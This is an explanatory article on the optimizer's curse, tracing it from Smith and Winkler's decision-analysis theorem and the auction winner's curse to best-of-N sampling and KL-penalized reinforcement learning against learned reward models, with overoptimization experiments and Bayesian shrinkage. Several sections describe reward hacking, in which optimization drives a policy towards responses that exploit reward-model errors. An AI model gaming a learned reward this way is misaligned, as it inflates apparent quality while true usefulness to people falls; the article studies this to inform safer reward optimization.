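# The optimizer's curse and uncertainty penalties on learned rewards

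## What is the optimizer's curse?

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of an option chosen for its high estimated value to be worth less than that estimate. It occurs even when every option's estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University, named it in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They were writing about business decisions in which an analyst ranks projects by expected value and the client takes the top one. The same thing happens whenever a person or a program ranks options by a noisy score and acts on the ranking, including when a program optimizes a score learned from data.

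Their first example has three options, each with a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each value separately, and each estimate is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, so the estimates are unbiased. The analyst then picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is above zero unless all three draws are below zero, which happens one time in eight. On average it is 0.85, even though the option's true value is zero. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces the example and generalizes it. If the three options share a true value μ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the highest estimate averages μ + 0.85σ. With ten options, it averages μ + 1.54σ.

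The optimizer's curse is that the selected option's estimated value is, on average, higher than its true value. The overstatement is the estimated value minus the true value. Smith and Winkler call it "expected disappointment", and Ben-Haim calls it "regret", which has a different meaning in most of decision theory (discussed below).

The bias comes from selecting the highest estimate. The estimate for the first of the three options is unbiased, meaning that its noise averages zero over all possible draws. The noise averages +0.85 in the third of draws where this option comes out on top and about −0.42 in the other two thirds, and these cancel. But the analyst acts on the estimate only when it is the highest, so the other draws never offset the +0.85.

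A second, independent estimate of the winner's value can correct the forecast. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through the paper, supposes that each option has two independent unbiased estimates. If the analyst selects an option using the first set and takes its value from the second, the average surprise is zero, because the noise in the second set did not affect the selection. Machine-learning practitioners hold back a test set for the same reason. However, data reserved for the second set can't help with the choice.

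### The theorem and its proof

Write μ(i) for the true value of option i and V(i) for its estimate. By "true value" Smith and Winkler mean the value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would arrive at. The estimates are conditionally unbiased if

E[V(i) | μ] = μ(i) for every i,

where μ on its own stands for all the true values together. In words: hold the true values fixed, repeat the estimation many times, and each estimate averages out to its own true value.

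Let s be the selected option, the one with the highest estimate, and let b be the option that is truly best. The theorem is that the expected overstatement, E[V(s) − μ(s) | μ], is never negative. The proof compares s with b:

V(s) − μ(s) ≥ V(s) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first step holds because b is truly best, so μ(b) is at least μ(s). The second holds because s has the highest estimate, so V(s) is at least V(b). The true values alone determine which option is b, so V(b) is an unbiased estimate of μ(b), and the right-hand side averages zero over the noise. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or more.

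Nothing in those lines needs normal distributions, equal noise or independent errors. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds the condition for escaping: the expected overstatement is zero only if the highest estimate falls on b with certainty. Any chance of its falling elsewhere makes the average positive. (If several options tie for best, b is one of them, named in advance. That is why the example with three zeros shows the curse at full strength even though no choice in it can be a mistake.)

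Dependence between the errors changes the size of the effect. Smith and Winkler give an example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, of two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's estimate overstates by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always go the same way, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overstatement is zero. An error common to all the options shifts every estimate equally and can't affect which one wins. The curse comes only from the part of the error that differs between options, and negatively correlated errors make it worse.

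### How fast it fades when the options differ

Three options with equal true values are close to the worst case, because noise alone determines which has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler therefore also considered true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, keeping the noise at standard deviation one. The overstatement falls as Δ grows, because the best option is chosen more often, and if it were always chosen, its estimate would be unbiased.

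The numbers printed in 2006 were too low, though, and a reader who relies on them will think the problem fades quickly. In their correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) attribute the low numbers to an error in their simulation model, which a consultant had pointed out, and give new figures. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's 2019 notes, which reproduce the uncorrected page.

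| Separation Δ | Expected overstatement as printed in 2006 | Corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Choosing well does little to prevent an inflated forecast. At a separation of 1.0, where neighbouring options differ by as much as the typical error, the analyst finds the best option 73% of the time and the overstatement is 0.54 standard deviations. At 2.0, the analyst finds it more than 90% of the time, and the overstatement is still 0.2 standard deviations.

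### Overstatement is not regret

Regret is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the selected one, or μ(b) − μ(s). Overstatement is how far the forecast for the selected option exceeds its true value. One can occur without the other. In the example where all three options have a true value of zero, the overstatement averages 0.85 but the regret is always zero.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, work this out for companies that run randomized experiments and deploy whichever version did best. They set the winner's estimate against two different yardsticks, the winner's own true value and the true value of the best option. The first gap is the overstatement. The second is smaller or equal, and the difference between the two gaps is the regret:

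[V(s) − μ(s)] − [V(s) − μ(b)] = μ(b) − μ(s).

In the three-option example at Δ = 1.0, integration gives an average of 1.22 for the highest estimate. The option with that estimate is worth 0.68 on average, and the best option is worth 1, so the average overstatement is 0.54 and the average regret is 0.32. The table printed in 2006 lists 0.22, less than half of the overstatement, which is the gap between the highest estimate and the best option's value. The table's other rows also match that gap to within about a hundredth, so the original simulation seems to have subtracted the value of the best option instead of the value of the selected one.

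Choosing the highest estimate is often still the right policy. If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options beforehand, the highest estimate is the best guide to the best option, and a correction can improve only the forecast of its value, not the choice. Berman and colleagues found much the same in simulations with two treatments. Wherever the treatments really differed, they recommend taking the higher raw average to keep regret low, but they recommend other methods for estimating the winner's value accurately unless the difference is large. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, illustrates the point with a decision tree. In each branch, the analyst sensibly takes the better-looking of two options, but then averages those winning estimates to value the whole tree, and the result is too high.

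The ranking itself can be wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others, because the noisiest options are the most likely to have inflated scores. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about the paper, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labeled 50, which is exact. On the other nine, the label is the true count plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. All nine hold 45 coins, but the highest label among them is 60. Someone who takes that box has an overstatement of 15 and a regret of 5, because the first box holds 5 more coins.

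A correction can reduce the overestimate of the chosen option's value, and it can also change which option is chosen. Lowering every estimate by the same amount can reduce the overestimate but doesn't change the choice. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which uses Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, can do both.

### Forerunners

The idea predates the term "optimizer's curse". In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why companies were earning so little on drilling rights they had won at auction in the Gulf of Mexico. The abstract of *On Competitive Bidding*, a later paper that modelled and supported their hypothesis, quotes them as saying that even if a company's estimates are correct on average over all the tracts it bids on, they will tend to be too high for the tracts it wins. Economists call this the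 winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) distinguishes two versions. In the harsher version, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the milder version, the tract is worth less than the winner's expert estimated, but the winner may still make a profit. The milder version is the same overstatement that occurs in the optimizer's curse, although the settings differ. In an auction, many bidders each have one estimate of the same object, while Smith and Winkler's decision maker has many objects and no rivals. A bidder can also allow for the competition by lowering the bid, which is not an option for the decision maker.

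Thaler also describes a classroom version by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson, who auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01 because selecting the highest bid more than offset the students' tendency to guess low.

Two other papers, neither about auctions, came close to the general result. In 1974 K. C. Brown noted that revenue estimates look biased for the investment projects a firm adopts, because the firm turns down projects with low estimates. In 1984 J. R. Harrison and J. G. March called the difference between outcome and estimate "postdecision surprise", a term Smith and Winkler later used.

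### From options to learned rewards

One of the older examples of the problem in artificial intelligence is in Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each situation and revises those estimates by trial and error. Each revision uses the highest estimate among the actions available next, so it is biased upward. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes the computer scientist Hado van Hasselt's fix. The algorithm keeps two sets of estimates from different data, chooses the action with one set and takes its value from the other, so the data used to choose an action is not also used to evaluate it.

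The newer case concerns language models. A language model answers a prompt by sampling a response from a probability distribution over possible responses, and researchers call that distribution the policy. To improve the responses, developers need a score for their quality, and nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good answer. So they ask people to compare. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and after many such comparisons the developers train a separate model, the reward model, to predict the choices. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

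P(a person prefers response y to response z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r̂(y) − r̂(z)])).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible. The score r̂(y) is the estimated reward, and the true reward r(y) is the quality it is meant to estimate, which usually nobody observes. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change these probabilities. Saying that a score overstates the true reward therefore assumes that both scales share a zero point, such as the average for ordinary responses.

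Best-of-N is the simpler of two common ways to use the score: draw N responses from the language model, score them all and keep the one with the highest estimated reward. This has the same form as Smith and Winkler's problem, with responses in place of options, r̂ in place of V and r in place of μ. Their problem assumes unbiased estimates, but learning r̂ from people's choices in a finite set of comparisons doesn't guarantee that.

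The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left alone, this would chase the estimated reward as far as it goes, so developers subtract a cost for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. The cost is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If π is the policy in training and π₀ the reference model, the algorithm maximizes

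average of r̂(y) over responses from π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over responses from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The exact solution has a simple form: π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β). With β = 1, a one-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds against another by about 2.7. With β = 0.1 the same lead multiplies them by about 22,000. A small β is thus a strong optimizer, much as a large N is.

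One reason to keep the policy near the reference model is that the reward model was trained on a limited range of responses. A response unlike those training examples is out of distribution, and the training comparisons provide little evidence about whether its score is right. For example, a reward model trained on short, tidy answers may give a long, rambling one a high or low score, because its training doesn't determine which. The KL penalty discourages such responses if the reference model rarely produces them, but it doesn't measure whether the reward model was trained on anything similar.

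Some reward models output an uncertainty along with the score, typically as a standard deviation. Calibration is how well that uncertainty matches the actual errors over a stated set of cases. If a calibrated model outputs a standard deviation of one and its errors are normally distributed, the true reward should be above the score minus 1.645 in 95% of cases.

The definition has to specify the set of cases, as the example with three true values of zero shows. Its estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of exactly one. Across all the estimates, a lower bound set at the estimate minus 1.645 falls below the true value 95% of the time, as it should. For the highest of each three estimates, the bound holds only if all three are below 1.645, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. The bound therefore fails nearly three times as often for the selected options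 as it does overall, even though the analyst reported the correct standard deviation.

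## How does the curse act on a learned reward model?

A trained reward model is a fixed function, so scoring the same response twice gives the same number with the same error. Its errors are still random in two ways. First, the language model draws its responses at random, so the error on a drawn response, e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y), is a random quantity. Second, the function depends on the training data. If different people had compared different pairs, training would have produced a different function with different errors.

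A learned reward model is a fixed function, so rescoring the winner can't correct its forecast. A second reward model trained on separate comparisons can, to the extent that its errors are independent of the first model's. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm queries the same reward model many times. If the model overrates bulleted lists, it does so on every query, and the policy drifts towards them. Random noise that changed with each query would mostly cancel out.

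If both scales have the same average over ordinary responses, the error averages zero over those responses. Smith and Winkler's theorem requires the stronger condition that the error averages zero at every level of true reward. To see what noise alone would do, we can assume this condition and normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ.

### Growth with the amount of search

Suppose first that N sampled responses all have the same true reward. Best-of-N then keeps the response with the largest error, and the average overstatement is the average of the largest of N errors. For any positive number t,

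exp(t · E[max e]) ≤ E[exp(t · max e)] ≤ N · exp(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, so exp(t E[max e]) ≤ E[exp(t max e)] for any t > 0. The largest exponential is at most the sum of all N, and each has mean exp(t²σ²/2) when the errors are normal. Taking natural logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max e] ≤ (log N)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log N). The proof doesn't require independent errors, so the bound also holds for correlated ones. When the errors are independent, the average maximum approaches the bound as N grows, a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to best-of-N.

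| N | Average largest error | Bound σ√(2 log N) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |

The growth is slow. Going from 10 responses to 1,000 costs a hundred times as much sampling and roughly doubles the overstatement.

Real responses differ in quality, so a high score partly reflects true reward. Suppose the true reward varies across responses with variance τ², independently of the error. The scores then have variance τ² + σ², and the winner's score averages √(τ² + σ²) times the figure in the table for σ = 1. A fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that average is true reward, and the rest is overstatement. With τ = σ = 1 and N = 100, the winner's score averages 3.55 and its true reward averages 1.77.

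*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this split for systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that tests best. Breeders use the same equation to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage will pass to its offspring. The paper also shows that a pass mark is enough to cause the problem, even with only one candidate. For example, a proposed change might make the system worse by one unit and be tested with noise of standard deviation one. If the system accepts the change only when it tests as an improvement, the accepted test results are too high by 1.53 units on average.

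In KL-penalized training, the penalty strength β takes the place of N. The exact solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r̂/β), which equals exp(r/β) · exp(e/β). Multiplying a normal density with mean zero and variance s² by exp(x/β) gives another normal density with the same variance and mean s²/β, as completing the square shows:

−x²/(2s²) + x/β = −(x − s²/β)²/(2s²) + constant.

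Since r and e are independent, each shifts separately. Compared with the reference model,

- the estimated reward rises by (τ² + σ²)/β,
- the true reward rises by τ²/β,
- the overstatement is σ²/β.

Halving β doubles all three. The share of the gain that is real stays at τ²/(τ² + σ²), the same as in best-of-N.

The same limit applies to both methods. If a quantity is normal with standard deviation σ under the reference model, no policy at KL distance K from that model can raise its average by more than σ√(2K). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove this for the true reward in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, and the same proof works for the error. The KL distance of best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is slightly less than log N, so this limit is close to the earlier bound.

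These formulas may not hold far from the reference model. With τ = σ = 1 and β = 0.1, they predict a true gain of 10 standard deviations at a KL distance of 100. Best-of-N would need more than e¹⁰⁰ samples to get that far from the reference model. Nobody could check whether rewards are still normally distributed among responses that rare.

### Unequal noise changes the choice

As with the boxes of gold coins, the option with the highest estimate can be a poor choice when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose every score is unbiased. One response is worth 10, and its score has noise of standard deviation 1. Another 100 responses are worth 1 each, and their scores have noise of standard deviation 4. The highest score among those 100 averages 1 + 4 × 2.51, or about 11, which is more than the good response usually gets.

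| Number of poor responses | Their average highest score | Chance of choosing the good response | Average true reward of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 | 87% | 8.8 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 32% | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 14.0 | under 1% | 1.0 |

The regret is 9 whenever a poor response wins, so more search does harm here. A correction can change the choice only if it lowers the noisy scores by more than the others. Reward models plausibly have errors like these, because people have compared far more responses of some kinds than of others.

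### Goodhart's curse and its variants

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), connected the optimizer's curse to learned values and coined the name "Goodhart's curse". The name combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky argues that a powerful optimizer of a proxy for human values will in effect search for the places where the proxy is too high, and will find larger errors the more widely it searches, even if the proxy is unbiased at each point.

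Yudkowsky's example has unequal noise. Five actions are worth $10 each, with noise of $2 in their estimates, and five are worth −$20 each, with noise of $100. The highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions about 90% of the time. But he conceded that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, and he included a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher. If the proxy and the true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest proxy is the best available strategy and will probably get a very high true value.

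Garrabrant went on to separate several mechanisms under the heading of Goodhart's law, and David Manheim helped turn his taxonomy into a paper, as MIRI's *New paper* (2018) recounts. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four. Two of them, causal and adversarial Goodhart, involve interventions that break the link between proxy and goal, or other agents who exploit the proxy. The other two need only selection:

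- **Regressional Goodhart.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting a high proxy also selects high noise. The optimizer's curse is this case.
- **Extremal Goodhart.** Selection reaches cases so unlike the observed ones that the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.

Extremal Goodhart can happen because the fitted relationship was too simple or because the relationship itself changes. In the first case, a straight line may fit well over the observed range and badly outside it, where the curved terms it omits become large. An example of the second is wind that exceeds what a gauge can measure. In both cases the error is systematic, so repeating the measurement under the same conditions would give much the same error.

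### The overoptimization experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as optimization gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used the score of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and optimized a language model against them by best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

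In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL distance, and a and b for fitted constants, the gold score followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N,
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its formula using values of N up to 1,000, then found that it still predicted well at values up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a fit made afterwards. They warn that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

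Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score declined more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were barely better than chance. Optimizing a 6-billion-parameter language model instead of a 1.2-billion one left the gap between the two scores almost unchanged. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

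The gold standard made the experiment affordable, but it is also the experiment's main weakness. It leaves out any mismatch between people's labels and what they want. The gold and trained models also shared an architecture, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to a human-written one. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL distance.

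Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-N experiment in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and N up to 8,192. They measured how high the gold score rose before it stopped improving. For their smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, this peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a square root and 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns to more data clearly diminish.

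The reason, in their theory, is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others. The data can at best identify the top few among the responses it covers. If every response in the data is relevant to the prompt, the true gain therefore has a ceiling of about τ√(2 log M), however far the policy moves. The simple formula τ²/β has no such ceiling because it assumes that every score is equally informative, however unusual the response.

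### What makes true reward fall

Equal, independent normal noise predicts a widening gap between estimated and true reward, but it can't produce the fall. Measuring both rewards from their averages under the reference model, the expected true reward at a given score is

E[r | r̂] = r̂ · τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The expected true reward always increases with r̂. Sampling more responses raises the winning score, so it also raises the expected true reward of the selected response, but by a smaller amount. Regret grows too, because the true reward of the best response increases faster with sample size than that of the selected one. With τ = σ = 1, the best of 100 responses has an average true reward of 2.51, while the selected one averages 1.77.

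Gao and colleagues make this argument about their own results: since the gold score fell, something other than equal normal noise was at work.

When noise is unequal, choosing the top-scoring response from a larger sample can lower the true value of the choice, even if every score is unbiased. Suppose that one response in ten from the language model is worth 10, scored with noise of standard deviation 1, and the rest are worth 1, with noise of standard deviation 4. A single draw is worth 1.9 on average. Best-of-10 yields 6.3 and best-of-30 yields 7.9, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. In still larger samples, noise more often gives a poor response the top score, so best-of-100 yields 7.0 and best-of-1,000 only 2.6. Heavy-tailed errors, in which huge mistakes are much more common than under a normal distribution, can also wipe out the gain, as Kwa, Thomas and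 Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove for KL-penalized training in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

The third possibility is systematic error, and Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization will then lengthen answers past the point where length helps. Let x be an answer's length, scaled to be standard normal under the reference model. Suppose the true reward is x − 0.1x² and the reward model has learned r̂ = x. For typical lengths (x between −1 and 1), the true and learned rewards differ by at most 0.1. KL-penalized training shifts the average of x to m = 1/β, which raises the estimated reward by m and the true reward by m − 0.1m². The true gain peaks at 2.5 when m = 5 and falls to zero at m = 10. Since d = m/√2 here, the true gain equals d(√2 − 0.2d), which has the same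 form as the curve fitted to best-of-N.

Gao and colleagues expect that extremal Goodhart causes most of the fall in their experiments. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation, that strong optimization moves the policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. This explanation is reasonable and fits the slower decline with larger reward models, but the fitted curves can't establish it, because unequal noise also makes true reward rise and then fall. Flawed reward models can produce other patterns too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward under increasing search can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover,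 depending on the conditions.

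## Why does Bayesian shrinkage remove the bias, and what must it get right?

A response with a noisy score of 3 is probably worth less than 3 if ordinary responses are worth 0. How much less depends on how noisy the score is and how often responses that good occur. Bayes' rule accounts for both. The analyst starts with a prior, which is the distribution of true values assumed before seeing any scores. Each score then updates the prior to a posterior distribution for that response's true value. *The Optimizer's Curse* proposes ranking options by their posterior means instead of their raw estimates, an approach Smith and Winkler call "disciplined skepticism".

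### The normal case

Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and each score V is the true value μ plus independent normal noise with variance σ². The posterior density of μ is proportional to the prior density times the density of the score:

exp(−(μ − m)²/(2τ²)) · exp(−(V − μ)²/(2σ²)).

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is also normal. Completing the square gives its mean and variance:

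E[μ | V] = m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²),

Var[μ | V] = wσ².

The posterior mean keeps a fraction w of the score's distance from the prior mean m. With no noise, w is 1 and the posterior mean equals the score. As the noise grows, w falls towards 0 and the posterior mean approaches m. In best-of-N, w was also the fraction of the gain that was real.

### Why the selection drops out

Write μ̂(i) for the posterior mean of option i given all the scores, and let s be the option with the highest posterior mean. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives the proof that the expected overstatement is zero. Once the scores are known, both s and μ̂(s) are fixed numbers, so

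E[μ̂(s) − μ(s) | V] = μ̂(s) − E[μ(s) | V] = 0.

The gap averages zero for every possible set of scores, so it averages zero overall. The proof doesn't depend on s having the highest posterior mean, so it also works if s is the option with the lowest, or is chosen by any other rule that depends only on the scores.

Smith and Winkler's first theorem averages over the noise with the true values fixed, whereas this proof fixes the scores and averages over the true values that could have produced them. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes them as preferring the second approach because the decision maker knows the scores when choosing, but not the true values.

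The same step shows that no other rule using the same scores can achieve a higher expected true value. If another rule picks option j, the expected true value of s minus that of j is μ̂(s) − μ̂(j), which is never negative. Regret can still be positive because the scores don't always determine which option is best.

The fraction w doesn't depend on N, even though the overstatement of the highest raw score grows with N. Shrinkage removes (1 − w)(V − m), which grows with the winning score. With m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, the best of 10 responses scores 2.18 on average and shrinkage removes 1.09. The best of 1,000 scores 4.58 on average and shrinkage removes 2.29. Each amount removed equals the average overstatement at that N.

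*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with a simulation of drug screening. Each of 1,000 runs had ten drugs, with true effects of variance 1 and measurement noise of variance 4. Senn kept one drug at random in half the runs and the drug with the highest measurement in the other half. For each group, he then fitted a line predicting true effect from measured effect. The slope was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners, close to the w = 0.2 that the formula gives for both.

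The guarantee holds on average over the prior, not separately for each true value. With w = 0.5, a response that is truly 2 points above the prior mean gets an average forecast of only 1 point above it. García Rasines makes a similar point about intervals in the lecture notes *Selective Inference*. If an analyst reports 90% posterior intervals only for positive measurements, the intervals still contain the true value 90% of the time on average over the prior. But the rate at particular true values varies much more than it would without selection.

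The posterior mean must also use all the scores, because they may share an error. Suppose τ = 1 and the only noise is an error of standard deviation 1 that shifts all 100 scores equally. The best response then always gets the highest score, and that score averages 2.51, the same as the response's true value. Applying w = 0.5 to each score separately would forecast 1.25, which is far too low. A correct analysis would use the average of the 100 scores to estimate the shared error and subtract it.

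### How shrinkage can reverse a choice

With unequal noise, shrinkage can change the choice. Take a prior with mean 0 and variance 1 and two responses:

| Response | Score | Noise (standard deviation) | w | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

B has the higher score, but A has the higher posterior mean. B would need a score of 8 for its posterior mean to match A's. The difference between their true values has a posterior mean of 1 in A's favour and a standard deviation of 1, so there is still a 16% chance that B is the better response.

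Shrinkage lowers A's score by 0.4 and B's by 2.4. These amounts depend on both the score and the noise, whereas a lower confidence bound subtracts a fixed multiple of the noise.

### Learning the prior from the scores

An analyst with many scores can estimate the prior from them. In the normal case the scores have variance τ² + σ², so if the noise variance σ² is known, subtracting it leaves τ². If the scores have variance 5 and the noise has variance 4, then τ² is 1 and w is 0.2.

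The noise variance can't be estimated from the scores alone, because every split of the total variance between truth and noise predicts the same distribution of scores. If the noise variance is really 4.5, w is only 0.1 and the forecast should move half as far from the prior mean. With a second, independent and unbiased rating of some of the responses, w can be estimated as the slope of the line that predicts the new ratings from the original scores.

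A hierarchical model treats m and τ² as unknown and gives them priors. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes Smith and Winkler's version, which moves each estimate towards a weighted average of the overall prior mean and the mean of the estimates. This suits reward models because their zero point can differ between prompts, and the scores for a prompt help to estimate its average.

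The statistician Andrew Gelman had the same idea independently. In his July 2026 blog post *The optimizer's curse*, he recalls a 2007 paper he wrote with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu that used hierarchical Bayesian inference to value decision trees. He considers Smith and Winkler's paper better.

A hierarchical model still needs assumptions, now about the prior's own parameters. Hayashi (2025) warns that these can affect the results considerably, and proposes a version built on a method that the statistician Bradley Efron set out in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). Efron's method avoids specifying the prior at all. Let f be the density of all the scores, π the prior density and φ the density of the noise, so that

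f(V) = ∫ π(μ) φ(V − μ) dμ.

For normal noise, differentiating φ(V − μ) with respect to V multiplies it by (μ − V)/σ². Dividing the derivative of f by f therefore gives (E[μ | V] − V)/σ², and rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

E[μ | V] = V + σ² · (slope of log f at V).

The prior no longer appears in the formula. Where higher scores are rarer, log f slopes downwards, so the correction lowers the score. For a normal prior, the formula reduces to the shrinkage derived above. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes the formula's use in genetics, where a study estimates the effects of many gene variants at once and the largest estimates tend to be too large.

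García Rasines reproduces an example of Efron's with 5,000 options. Their true values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the analyst wants forecasts for the top 100. Under the exponential prior, a score of 5 should shrink to 4.0. A normal prior with the same mean and variance would shrink it to 3.0, because very good options are much rarer under a normal distribution.

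Efron estimates f from the scores. He sorts them into bins, counts them and fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the counts. The curve's slope is hardest to estimate at the very top, where there are few scores and where the selected option lies. The method also requires a known σ², which can't be determined from a reward model's scores.

### The dispute over selection

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that Bayesians don't correct an estimate for having been picked as the highest, although classical statisticians agree that it needs correcting. With a vague prior, meaning a very large τ², w is close to 1, so the posterior mean is almost the same as the raw score. It isn't obvious why a Bayesian should accept a number that a classical statistician considers too high.

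The contradiction disappears because a vague prior is a strong assumption about the options. It implies that their true values are spread much more widely than the noise. If that were so, the top score would nearly always belong to the best option and would need little correction. If the true values are closer together than the prior implies, the proof no longer applies, because its last step requires the analyst's prior to match the distribution that the true values came from.

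Senn explains that a normal prior with a known mean and variance contains a great deal of information. The nine losing drugs in his simulation add nothing to the forecast for the winner because the prior already describes the whole population of drugs. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, shows how much data it would take to know this much. When he drew true values from a normal prior and plotted their distribution, ten or a hundred draws matched the prior's curve poorly, and a thousand matched it only fairly well. Even a vague prior specifies its curve exactly, and Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, calls such priors "infinitely informative about themselves".

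If the population is uncertain, the other options do matter. In his 2008 paper, Senn supposes that the drugs belong to a chemical class with an unknown average. The total prior variance stays at 1, and a part γ² of it is variation between drugs within the class. In one example the winner measures 3, the others average 1, and the noise variance is 0.5. Treating the drugs as independent gives a forecast of 2.0 for the winner. With ten drugs, his model gives

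- 1.14 if γ² = 0 (all the drugs in the class are equally good),
- 1.73 if γ² = 0.25,
- 2.00 if γ² = 0.5,
- 2.12 if γ² = 0.75.

The number of options now affects the forecast, because more options provide more information about the class. But ranking highest still has no effect of its own. Any drug with the same measurement would get the same forecast if the other drugs had the same average.

Senn adds a case in which a Bayesian must allow for selection. Someone takes 200 measurements of one drug, splits them into ten groups and reports only the highest group average. All ten averages estimate the same quantity, so the nine unreported ones are relevant evidence. The equivalent for reward models would be to score one response with ten models and report the highest score as if it were the only one.

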